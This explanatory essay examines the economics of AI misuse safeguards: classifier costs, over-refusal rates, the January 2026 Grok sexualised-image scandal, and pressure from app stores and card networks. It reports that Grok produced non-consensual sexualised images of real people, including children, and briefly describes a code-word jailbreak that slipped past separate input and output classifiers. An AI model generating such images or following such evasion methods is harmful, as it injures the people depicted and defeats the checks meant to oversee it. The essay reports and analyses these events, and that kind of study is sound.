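# Commercial incentives for and against AI misuse safeguards

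## What misuse safeguards are and what they cost a developer

AI misuse safeguards are measures that the developer of an AI model uses to stop or detect users who try to do harm with it. They include identity checks on new accounts, training that makes a model decline certain requests, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring of accounts over time. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all use several of these. They spend money on computing and salaries to run them, and they lose business from people whom a filter wrongly turns away. Developers recover some of this cost, because safeguards can prevent a scandal that might reduce sales, and corporate buyers may insist on filters before signing. But customers also dislike refusals, and a rival's model may refuse less often. How far commercial incentives alone will lead a developer to guard against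 misuse depends on the kind of misuse, and particularly on who is harmed.

### Misuse and accident

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Their example is a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. They separate misuse from mistakes, in which the system causes harm that nobody intended. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, makes much the same distinction between malicious use and malfunctions.

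The distinction between accidents and misuse matters a good deal to a developer's finances. The victim of an accident is often a customer, who complains and leaves, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault. A customer who misuses the product is satisfied with it, and the people he defrauds or attacks mostly have no contract with the developer or subscription to cancel.

### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

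The first safeguard is a check on who can open an account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes two kinds. Sanctions screening blocks users whose location or internet address is in a sanctioned country, and identity verification resembles the "know your customer" checks that banks use. Someone with a stolen identity or a service that disguises their location can evade these checks without much difficulty, and both checks put off honest people who would rather stay anonymous. Once a developer has checked who a customer is and what they want the model for, it can also relax its other safeguards for that customer. This arrangement is called verified access, or often "trusted access" by developers.

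A request from an admitted account then goes to an input classifier, an AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that scores text and flags forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built Anthropic's version from a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They called this list a constitution. They used a language model to generate example requests and answers from the list, then trained the classifier on these examples together with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

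If the input classifier does not flag a request, the request goes to the main model, whose own training is the next safeguard. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour, including declined requests, and then reinforce the replies that human raters prefer. This requires no separate system when the model is in use, but it is weak protection against people who try to get around it. Sharma and colleagues tested a Claude model on a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, and found that it blocked 14% with refusal training alone and more than 95% with classifiers added. Protection is even weaker for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

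An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, because customers expect the text to appear immediately. It estimates from the text so far whether the whole answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks that exploited the gap between separate input and output classifiers. They told the model to write "food flavorings" wherever it meant a chemical reagent, so the answer seemed harmless when checked without the question. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that produced it. When any of these classifiers flags something, the developer can refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback.

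Some misuse is visible only across many sessions. A user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, or spread the steps over several accounts, so that no single request triggers a filter. Developers therefore also look for patterns, such as repeated probing of the same sensitive subject. Shah and colleagues propose restricting users who often trigger the monitors, with a ban as the strongest restriction. The Frontier Model Forum points out that it is difficult to define a suspicious pattern that does not also match a biologist's legitimate work, or to search for one without intruding on users' privacy.

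### Computing, delay and staff

The best figures are for computing, because Anthropic has published them twice. Sharma and colleagues put the overhead of their 2025 system at 23.7%: for every dollar of computing that went into answers, the classifiers took roughly another 24 cents. Refusals on real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. A good deal of tuning lay behind those numbers, since an earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and no company could sell that. The 0.38 also deserves less weight than its two decimals suggest. It comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, which makes about 19 extra refusals, and from a filter for chemical weapons alone. With a constitution that took in biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. (A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier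 flags; over-refusal is the wider term for declining or blocking harmless requests, whether a classifier or the model's own training is at fault.)

Screening was expensive because one language model was checking another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a checker as capable as the model it checks can double the bill. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reduced the expense by checking most traffic cheaply and spending more only on the doubtful part. Cunningham and colleagues began with an exchange classifier, which cost 50% more than the old pair of filters. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. Finally, they replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a small formula applied to numbers the main model already computes internally, so the first check costs almost nothing.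 The table shows their results for each stage. A serious breach is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
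| Light classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first column of figures compares each system's computing with that of the older classifiers, not with that of the model itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the model's computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The saving in computing is better supported than the drop in refusals. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but within the table the drop is from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

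Other developers have used more computing for safeguards. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches. It takes this much because a reasoning model works through OpenAI's written policy for each case, which lets the company change the policy without retraining. OpenAI often starts a new model under stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns what risks arise in use.

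Delay is a smaller problem, though users notice it. In a test of 200 queries, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measured a median delay of 0.67 seconds for one screening model and 1.83 seconds for two in sequence. Together, the two models cost 24 cents per thousand queries. OpenAI avoids some of the wait by running its slower check while the model answers and intervening if the check finds something, but the user may already have read part of the answer by then.

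Staff costs are harder to estimate. People have to write the constitutions, review flagged accounts and, above all, attack the system before criminals do. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to break its 2025 prototype and paid them a total of $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours. These bounties are probably a small part of the total cost, since the 2026 paper has 29 authors, all Anthropic employees.

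### Sales lost to false positives

A user who meets a wrongful refusal may rephrase the question, complain or cancel. Wrongful refusals disproportionately affect experts, because much expert knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. A filter meant to stop hackers, for example, mostly inconveniences people who work in computer defense. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless questions about computer security. In setting the thresholds for their own probes, they weighted an error on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because they wanted to flag almost no ordinary users.

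A developer can avoid some false positives by paying for a better classifier. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of screening models, found that newer or larger models in the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms but caught hardly any more misuse. Part of what a developer spends on computing for safeguards therefore goes toward keeping customers.

The rarity of misuse makes these problems worse. In an invented example that the rest of the argument will also use, a developer handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are misuse. Its classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate sessions. It therefore stops 95 cases of misuse and blocks about 100,000 legitimate sessions, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If each false positive costs the developer an average of $0.50, the classifier costs about $50,000, or $526 for every misuse it stops.

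### When a filter pays for itself

Whether $526 is a good price depends on who is buying. Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and is therefore missing from its price, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The harm from misuse can be an externality too. If a subscriber uses a developer's product to swindle a pensioner, the developer does not bear the pensioner's loss unless something makes it do so.

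Several things can put part of it there: customers who leave after a scandal, a fine, damages in court, removal from an app store. The returned share is the fraction of a misuse's total harm that reaches the developer by such routes. It is seldom anywhere near 100%, if only because the law limits what a victim can recover and a victim may never learn which model the offender used. A developer that cares only about profit will then adopt a stricter filter when

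misuse prevented × harm per case × returned share > added cost,

where the added cost takes in computing, delay and staff as well as lost sales. All the quantities are changes. What counts is the extra misuse that the stricter setting stops and the extra cost it brings, compared with the filter already in place.

If each misuse in the invented case does $10,000 of harm and 20% of that returns to the developer, preventing one saves the developer $2,000, which is more than the $526 it costs. If each misuse instead does $1 million of harm and only 0.01% returns, the developer saves $100 and loses $426 on each one it prevents. It will leave the filter off, although the filter would cost $50,000 and spare other people about $95 million in harm. The developer has less reason to prevent misuse in the second case because the harm is 100 times larger but the share that returns is 2,000 times smaller.

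These verdicts depend heavily on the false-positive rate, which varies widely in practice. At the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, the invented filter would block only 5,000 honest sessions and cost $26 per misuse stopped, so even the million-dollar harm would justify it. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) cites Anthropic's own session average of under 5% for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a much newer model. At a full 5%, the cost would rise to about $2,600 per misuse stopped, and even the $10,000 harm would not justify the filter. Fallback reduces the cost of each false positive, because a customer who gets a weaker answer has less reason to leave than one who gets none.

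Computing and staff also add to the cost. If a session costs two cents to serve (also an invented figure), the 23.7% computing overhead of 2025 adds $47,400 across the 10 million sessions, nearly as much as the false positives in the original example. An overhead of 1% adds $2,000. Testing is a fixed cost. Anthropic's $95,000 in bounties would add $1,000 per misuse stopped if the developer had only these sessions, and $10 if it had a hundred times as many. Other things being equal, safeguards therefore cost large developers less per misuse stopped than they cost small ones.

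The rule also uses "prevented" in a narrow sense. If a developer's filter refuses a swindler who then turns to a competitor's model, the first developer counts the misuse as prevented, even though the swindler may still defraud the pensioner.

Actual developers only partly fit this picture of a profit-seeking firm that knows what its safeguards cost and prevent. Nobody has a reliable count of the misuse that filters miss. Developers also have motives other than profit. Founders and employees have convictions about what their models should not do, and companies make public promises they may want to keep. Sharma and colleagues present their classifiers as part of the work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated comparable documents in 2025,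 most of them under no legal duty to do so.

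## How public scandals push developers to add filters

Misuse usually hurts a developer fastest through scandal. A lawsuit takes years, but hostile headlines can appear within days, and a company can tighten a filter almost as fast. Usually, users or researchers notice that a product will make something harmful and post screenshots. Reporters try the same thing and ask the company about it, politicians demand action, and the company restricts the product, often before any law requires it to.

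Microsoft faced such a scandal in January 2024, when sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the message board 4chan and on X (formerly Twitter), where one post drew more than 47 million views before it disappeared. Sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement are known as non-consensual intimate imagery. Fans, campaigners and American politicians protested, Microsoft's chief executive responded, and the company changed the image model in its Designer tool to prevent further abuse. Microsoft earns most of its revenue from other businesses and had little to gain from being known for fake pornography. A scandal two years later is a harder test, because the developer had more to gain from the traffic.

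### The Grok images of January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. It has its own app and website, but X users could also prompt it publicly by tagging its account. Someone could reply to a woman's photo with "put her in a bikini", and the account would post the altered photo in the same thread, where she and her followers would see it. Reporters noticed such requests in May 2025, but this had little effect. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

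Researchers could see the problem immediately because the Grok account posted the images publicly. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, conservatively estimated that the account posted one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to the newsletter Indicator. On 5 January the Paris non-profit AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a count of more than 20,000 images, 53% of which showed people in minimal attire. By then newspapers around the world were covering the story. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted an apparent admission that the chatbot had generated: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The company itself answered reporters with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

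The best-known estimate came later in the month from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes how the CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that the account had posted since 29 December. The CCDH used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the person looked, then checked all the images of children by hand, as Red Hot Cyber reports. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images (65%) and 101 sexualised images of children (0.5%). Scaling these counts to the full total gives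 3,002,712 and 23,338.

Both numbers are less exact than they look. Sampling error barely affects the larger one, but the estimate for children rests on only 101 cases and could reasonably be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more. The CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing and did not look at the requests, so its three million is not a count of victims and includes invented people and users who asked for pictures of themselves. Conger and colleagues ran two other models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by eye, and produced a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the total. Even that is far more than the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted at its peak in 2023.

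Governments responded unusually fast. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until the 9th to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on the 12th (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on the 11th and the Philippines on the 16th. California's attorney general began an inquiry on the 14th. The European Commission opened proceedings on the 26th under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and could fine X up to 6% of its turnover (El Español, 2026, *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas*). Three US senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores (Office of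 Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*), and Apple threatened to remove Grok (OECD, *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal*).

### What xAI changed, and what it left alone

X introduced its first restriction on 8 January, or 9 January by some accounts, when it limited image creation by the Grok account to users who paid for premium features. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still create images that undressed strangers, and Engadget complained that X had turned the abuse into a premium feature. The Grok app and website stayed open to people who didn't pay.

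*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X went further on 14 January. X stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, including paying ones. It also blocked the creation of such images anywhere on X in places where they are illegal, and continued to limit image creation through the account to paying users. In March xAI reportedly limited image generation on the app and website to paying users too, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the limit on X.

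A real restriction therefore came two weeks after Musk's bikini picture and more than seven months after the press began reporting the same abuse. Cost does not explain the delay. *Grok'd*, a study by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found similar or repeated wording in more than half of the requests it collected. Blocking a few dozen phrases would have stopped many of the requests, at least until users learned to rephrase them.

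The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the restrictions. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, inventing stories in which the subject had not agreed. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 17 of those 45 cases, a reporter had told Grok that the picture was meant to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, it produced them in 29 of 43 attempts, a drop small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly the same requests.

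The public account improved. The Reuters reporters agreed that it no longer produced nearly as many of the images, and Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Most of the gaps were outside that account. A reporter for The Verge found that Grok would still undress him on its website without asking him to open an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Five months after the scandal, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described a review of hundreds of public links on Grok.com, dozens of which led to sexualised images or videos. Some users had recently shared such links on X.

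### Whether customers punished xAI

Figures for downloads and use all rose during the scandal. Molla, in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*, found that Grok rose from 44th to 4th place in Apple's App Store and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play. On 6 January X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites data from the research firm Apptopia putting Grok's share of the American market at 14% in December and 17.8% in January. (These percentages seem to compare only the three largest chatbots, since the January shares of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%.) Grok's share had grown by about 1.1 points a month over the previous 11 months, so its growth in the month of the scandal was more than three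 times the usual pace.

The scandal may not have caused the growth. An analyst consulted by Reuters thought the biggest reason was promotion on X, which had put Grok in its navigation bar and bundled it with paid subscriptions. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026), which first reported Apptopia's data, links part of the rise over the year to sexual content. Nobody has separated the effects of promotion, sexual content and free publicity. The figures do rule out a visible exodus of users.

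Subscriptions rose too. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early February and published some of its accounts as it prepared to go public. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that revenue from Grok and X subscriptions grew by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, after growing by $365 million in all of 2025, and that Grok had 1.9 million paying subscribers by the end of March. The January paywall may have contributed, but the company has not published how many people subscribed to make images or how many cancelled in disgust.

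Advertising was the only revenue line that fell. Zeff and Dave report that ad sales dropped by $100 million in the first quarter, which SpaceX attributed to an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. That may be true, but a company about to sell shares has reason to prefer a temporary technical explanation to a boycott, and there is no public figure for how many advertisers left over the images. PC Gamer notes that the filing itself lists "user or advertiser backlash" among the risks of Grok's more permissive modes.

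There is little sign that investors punished xAI either. The SpaceX deal valued xAI at $250 billion, but Musk ran both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what an outside investor would have paid.

The clearest costs came from courts and governments. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the Grok images. That is about a sixth of the AI division's $3.2 billion revenue in 2025, although the reserve also covers other disputes and SpaceX may never pay all of it. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the company also told investors that inquiries into the images could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". But the bans were short. The Philippines lifted its ban after five days, Malaysia after 12 and Indonesia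 after 22.

Some of the harm did come back to xAI, but little of it seems to have come through customers. If the publicity brought Grok new users, it may even have increased sales, and xAI would have had a commercial reason to restrict Grok only as much as regulators required.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Economists can use an event study to measure the damage a scandal does to a publicly traded company. They estimate how the share price would have moved without the news, given the rest of the market, and subtract that from how it actually moved. The sum of these differences over several days is the cumulative abnormal return. Economists could not do this for xAI, which was a private company in January.

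Evidence from other companies is scarce. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) examined five American firms and found an average short-term loss of 21.04% of their value, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. Economists who have studied cyberattacks using far larger samples find average losses nearer 1%. In a sample of five, one firm that was already in trouble can greatly increase the average loss.

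The 21% average also does not separate misuse from factual errors and other faults. Those faults are more likely to drive customers away because the victims are often customers themselves, so even a reliable estimate of the damage from errors would probably overstate what a developer loses through misuse. The financial firms also provide a different service from a chatbot company, and their customers had savings at stake.

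### When a scandal works

The most useful evidence in the affair comes from comparing Grok's public account with its private app. The same company offered much the same tool in both during the same weeks, but everybody could see what the account made. The company restricted the account within two weeks of the surge, while the app went on producing sexualised images, at first even for people who paid nothing.

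Public images were also a tiny part of Grok's output. In February an xAI executive told staff that the company's tools had generated six billion images in 30 days, or about 200 million a day. At the height of the scandal, the X account had posted about half a million a day, roughly 0.25% of that. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and the executive was boasting, and most of the six billion images may have been harmless. Still, a scandal depends on abuse that outsiders can count, and nobody outside the company can count the abusive images among the six billion.

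People must also be able to tell whose product was used. Grok's account name appeared on every picture it made. The Swift images surfaced on 4chan and X, not in Microsoft's Designer, so Microsoft had no reason to act until somebody connected them to the company. A pensioner defrauded with a chatbot's help often cannot tell which product was used, and in those cases newspapers don't name a developer.

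A scandal puts more pressure on a developer when the harm comes quickly, because reporters can cover the product and the harm in the same story. A fake nude does harm the day it appears, and reporters had new cases to cover on each of the nine days of the Grok surge. If the harm came a year after the conversation that made it possible, the developer might have replaced the model by then, and few readers would care how the old one had behaved.

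Lastly, someone has to complain. Conger and colleagues quoted a woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January about an altered picture of herself. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, appeared in the CCDH's sample. Grok would still undress men after it had largely stopped undressing women, which suggests that xAI fixed what people had complained about, though this finding rests on one reporter's test.

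These conditions come from two cases, both about sexual images and both known because they became scandals. The conditions are also not sufficient. In the spring of 2025, Grok's images were already public, bore its name, appeared immediately and showed real women, yet xAI left the feature unchanged. The scale changed in January, turning scattered complaints into an international story. A developer can therefore leave a fault in place for months, and perhaps never face consequences, even if the fault would be ruinous once widely reported.

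### The objection that scandal buys cosmetic fixes

Critics could fairly say that xAI reduced its own embarrassment without stopping the abuse. A profit-seeking developer has a reason to do this, because it can save money by reducing either the harm or the share of the harm that comes back to it as costs. A filter that refuses to undress anybody reduces the harm. Moving the same images from a public thread to a private app mainly reduces the share that comes back, and it annoys fewer customers. Musk's remarks suggest that he preferred the second approach. In March, according to PC Gamer, he was still saying that the image tool, Grok Imagine, should allow whatever an R-rated film allows.

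The public restrictions still helped the people in the photos, because much of the cruelty lay in the publicity. A woman found the altered picture under her own post, where colleagues and strangers could see it and from where it could spread. The restrictions ended that on X, though a determined user could still make the picture in private and pass it on.

Some developers have been less grudging. Microsoft changed the model itself in 2024, and in the Reuters test three of Grok's rivals refused every request, though none had had a scandal as large as Grok's. Fear of one may be part of the reason, since Google and Meta sell advertising to companies that would hate to appear beside such images. The rivals could also have refused out of conviction or because of the law, and the test results don't show which motives applied. If fear does play a part, scandals have more effect than the record of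 fixes shows, because they also influence companies that weren't involved.

Whether a fix lasts depends largely on whether anyone checks it later. Reuters reporters checked after two weeks and WIRED after five months, and both found a good deal that the January announcements had not stopped. Malaysia and the Philippines had already restored access before Reuters ran its second round of tests, although those reporters were in Britain and the United States and Grok may have behaved better in Asia. The European Commission said in January that X's measures were inadequate, and a spokesman wanted the images gone altogether. The Commission had still not announced an outcome when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed the case in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She found that X had already filed three of the annual risk reports the law requires, and none had mentioned Grok as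 a risk.

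## Rules set by app stores, card networks and advertisers

Apple, Visa and Mastercard are gatekeepers, because developers have to go through them to reach much of their market. Apple could remove Grok from its App Store, where the app had just climbed to fourth place. This gave Apple leverage over xAI that a woman who found an altered picture of herself on X didn't have, though she could complain to the company. Visa and Mastercard have similar power over sites that sell subscriptions by card. In 2025 and 2026, gatekeepers used their position to change what several AI products would generate.

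### Why gatekeepers have power, and why they use it

A gatekeeper such as an app store has more leverage over a developer than a single customer does, because it can cut off everyone who comes through its channel, while the developer will hardly notice one cancelled subscription. Apple says in its *App Review Guidelines* that the App Store has an audience of more than a billion people. Apple also reviews each app before it goes on sale and can keep rejecting an update until the developer fixes it.

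The risk of removal from an app store changes a developer's calculation. The hypothetical developer from earlier left its filter off because the filter cost $50,000 and the developer bore only 0.01% of the $1 million of harm from each misuse. Suppose it also makes $5 million of profit through an app store, and running without the filter raises its chance of removal by two percentage points. That adds an expected loss of $100,000, twice the cost of the filter, so the developer switches the filter on.

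The size of the harm does not affect that second calculation. The developer would make the same choice if each misuse cost its victim ten dollars, and would go back to leaving the filter off if the store had no rule against the million-dollar harm. How much misuse gatekeepers prevent therefore depends on what they forbid, which they decide largely based on their own risks.

Apple's risk is partly legal. The company has long defended its control of the App Store by arguing that its review process keeps users safer, as MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* explains. In a January letter released by Senator Ron Wyden's office, three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, and wrote that inaction would undermine the companies' safety claims "in public and in court".

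Card networks are concerned about the sales themselves because they earn money from each card sale, including sales of illegal material. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to the pornography site Pornhub in 2020 (404 Media, *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*), and Mastercard tightened its rules for all adult sites the following year.

### What Apple and Google forbid

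Apple bans offensive and upsetting material from its App Store, including anything "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy". It also bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". If an app carries material from its users, the developer must filter it, let people report it and be able to block abusive users. Apple may remove an app without notice if people mainly use it for pornography, bullying or the "objectification of real people".

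None of these rules mentions AI, and Apple keeps them vague on purpose. It describes where the line is by quoting a Supreme Court justice's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". Developers can't tell in advance what Apple will reject, but the vagueness lets Apple act quickly on a new kind of abuse. Apple can act if it finds an image creepy, without having to prove, as a prosecutor would, that the image broke a particular law.

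Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy makes developers of chatbots and image generators on its Play store responsible for "prohibiting and preventing the generation of Restricted Content", such as material that helps people exploit children. These apps must also let users report offensive output without leaving the app, and Google tells developers to use those reports to improve their filters. Google's examples of violations include non-consensual sexual deepfakes, recordings of real people that help scammers, and malicious code. The policy does not cover apps that merely host AI-generated material, but it does cover a social network with its own image generator.

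### Apple's private threat to xAI

The senators sent their letter on 9 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple, Google Pressured to Ban Musk’s X, Grok Apps*. Apple said nothing in public but replied to the senators on 30 January. The reply became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a copy.

9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the letter, in which Apple wrote that it had received complaints, seen the news coverage and found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines. Apple contacted the teams behind both apps and demanded a plan for better moderation. xAI submitted an update of the Grok app, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". After reviewing revised versions of both apps, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.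 After further changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok, which it judged "substantially improved", and it never removed either app.

MacRumors calls Apple the instigator of xAI's restrictions, and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* also uses the letter to explain why xAI announced so many overlapping changes that month. Apple probably did contribute, since few companies would ignore two rejections and a threat of removal. But regulators were pressing xAI during the same weeks, and three countries blocked Grok. Apple was also writing to politicians who had accused it of doing nothing, so it had a strong reason to emphasize its own role. The accounts of the letter do not date the rejections, so it is hard to match them to the restrictions of 8 and 14 January.

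Apple's standard for approval does not seem to have been very high. Two or three days before Apple told the senators that Grok had substantially improved, Reuters reporters still got sexualised or humiliating pictures from it in most of their attempts. In April NBC News documented dozens of new cases from the previous month. By then there were far fewer images than in January, but some users had learned to ask for towels, sports bras or skintight Spider-Man-style costumes instead of bikinis.

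heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* raises the suspicion that Apple and Google treat the apps of rich companies with kid gloves. The letter partly answers it, because Apple did act. But Apple let xAI try at least three times and kept the threat private, although its guidelines allowed removal without notice for some of this behaviour. Removing one of the most popular apps in the store would also have angered many iPhone owners, and xAI presumably knew that. A small developer has less reason to think that Apple is bluffing.

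Apple has since written this procedure into its rules on user-generated content, in a June addition quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple will ask the developer to remove any forbidden material it finds and to provide a plan for better compliance, and it may remove the app if the response is inadequate. "Egregious or repeated behavior" can lead to immediate removal. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the old and new guidelines sentence by sentence and listed no change to the general ban on offensive content.

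### The card networks' rules on AI images

Visa has no direct contract with most of the sites that accept its cards. It works through acquirers, the banks that connect merchants to its network, and many small sites also have a payment processor between them and the bank. The processor can drop a site that might get it into trouble with the bank, and the bank can drop a site that might get it into trouble with Visa.

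Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* bans the use of the company's network to buy content, including computer-generated content, that depicts non-consensual sexual behaviour or the sexual abuse of children. The first ban concerns the behaviour an image shows, and a fake nude of a woman standing in her kitchen shows no non-consensual behaviour, even though she never agreed to the image. Visa's required age and consent checks matter more for such images. Acquirers must make sure that adult sites keep records about every person depicted, and a site that sells fake nudes of strangers can't have a record of their consent.

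Visa also assigns merchants category codes, including one for adult content. Feebeck (2026), in *Visa Updates Guidelines for Adult Content, Dating, and Escort Services*, reports that this code now includes AI-generated adult content. Sites with that code pay higher fees and face closer scrutiny. According to Visa, an acquirer must register before it takes on these high-risk merchants and needs separate approval for each category in the riskiest tier. G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program* puts the fine for taking on high-risk merchants without registration at up to $100,000 a month. An acquirer that kept a hypothetical 3% of each sale would have to process about $3.3 million a month for a site to cover the maximum fine.

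Mastercard set similar rules in 2021, telling banks to certify that each seller of adult content has effective controls over illegal material (*Protecting our network, protecting you*). Sellers need "clear, unambiguous and documented consent" from the people involved, according to a Mastercard executive quoted in The Christian Post's *Mastercard changes rules for credit card payments to porn sites*. Segpay, a payment processor, adds that sites must deal with takedown requests within seven days and send their acquiring bank a monthly report. Mastercard designed these rules for sites that publish videos of real performers. Applied to AI images, they would effectively prohibit sexual pictures of any real person who had not given documented consent.

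### Civitai and Tensor.Art

These rules affected Civitai in 2025. The company runs a large site where people share AI image models and use them to generate pictures, paying in a site currency called Buzz. Much of the material was pornographic, and some models reproduced the faces of specific real people. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly reported that users were making non-consensual pornography with these models.

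Civitai later wrote that payment processors had told it in January to remove all adult material or lose the ability to take payments (Civitai, 2025). It tried to satisfy them without removing everything. In the spring it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes. It also stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made this content harder to find, but did not yet ban it.

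Civitai's card processor left despite the new bans. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports the announcement that card payments would stop on Friday 23 May. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai added that the processor had pulled out a day early, without warning. Users asked why Civitai did not reverse the bans, since they had failed to keep the processor. It replied that specialist processors would not even open discussions without them.

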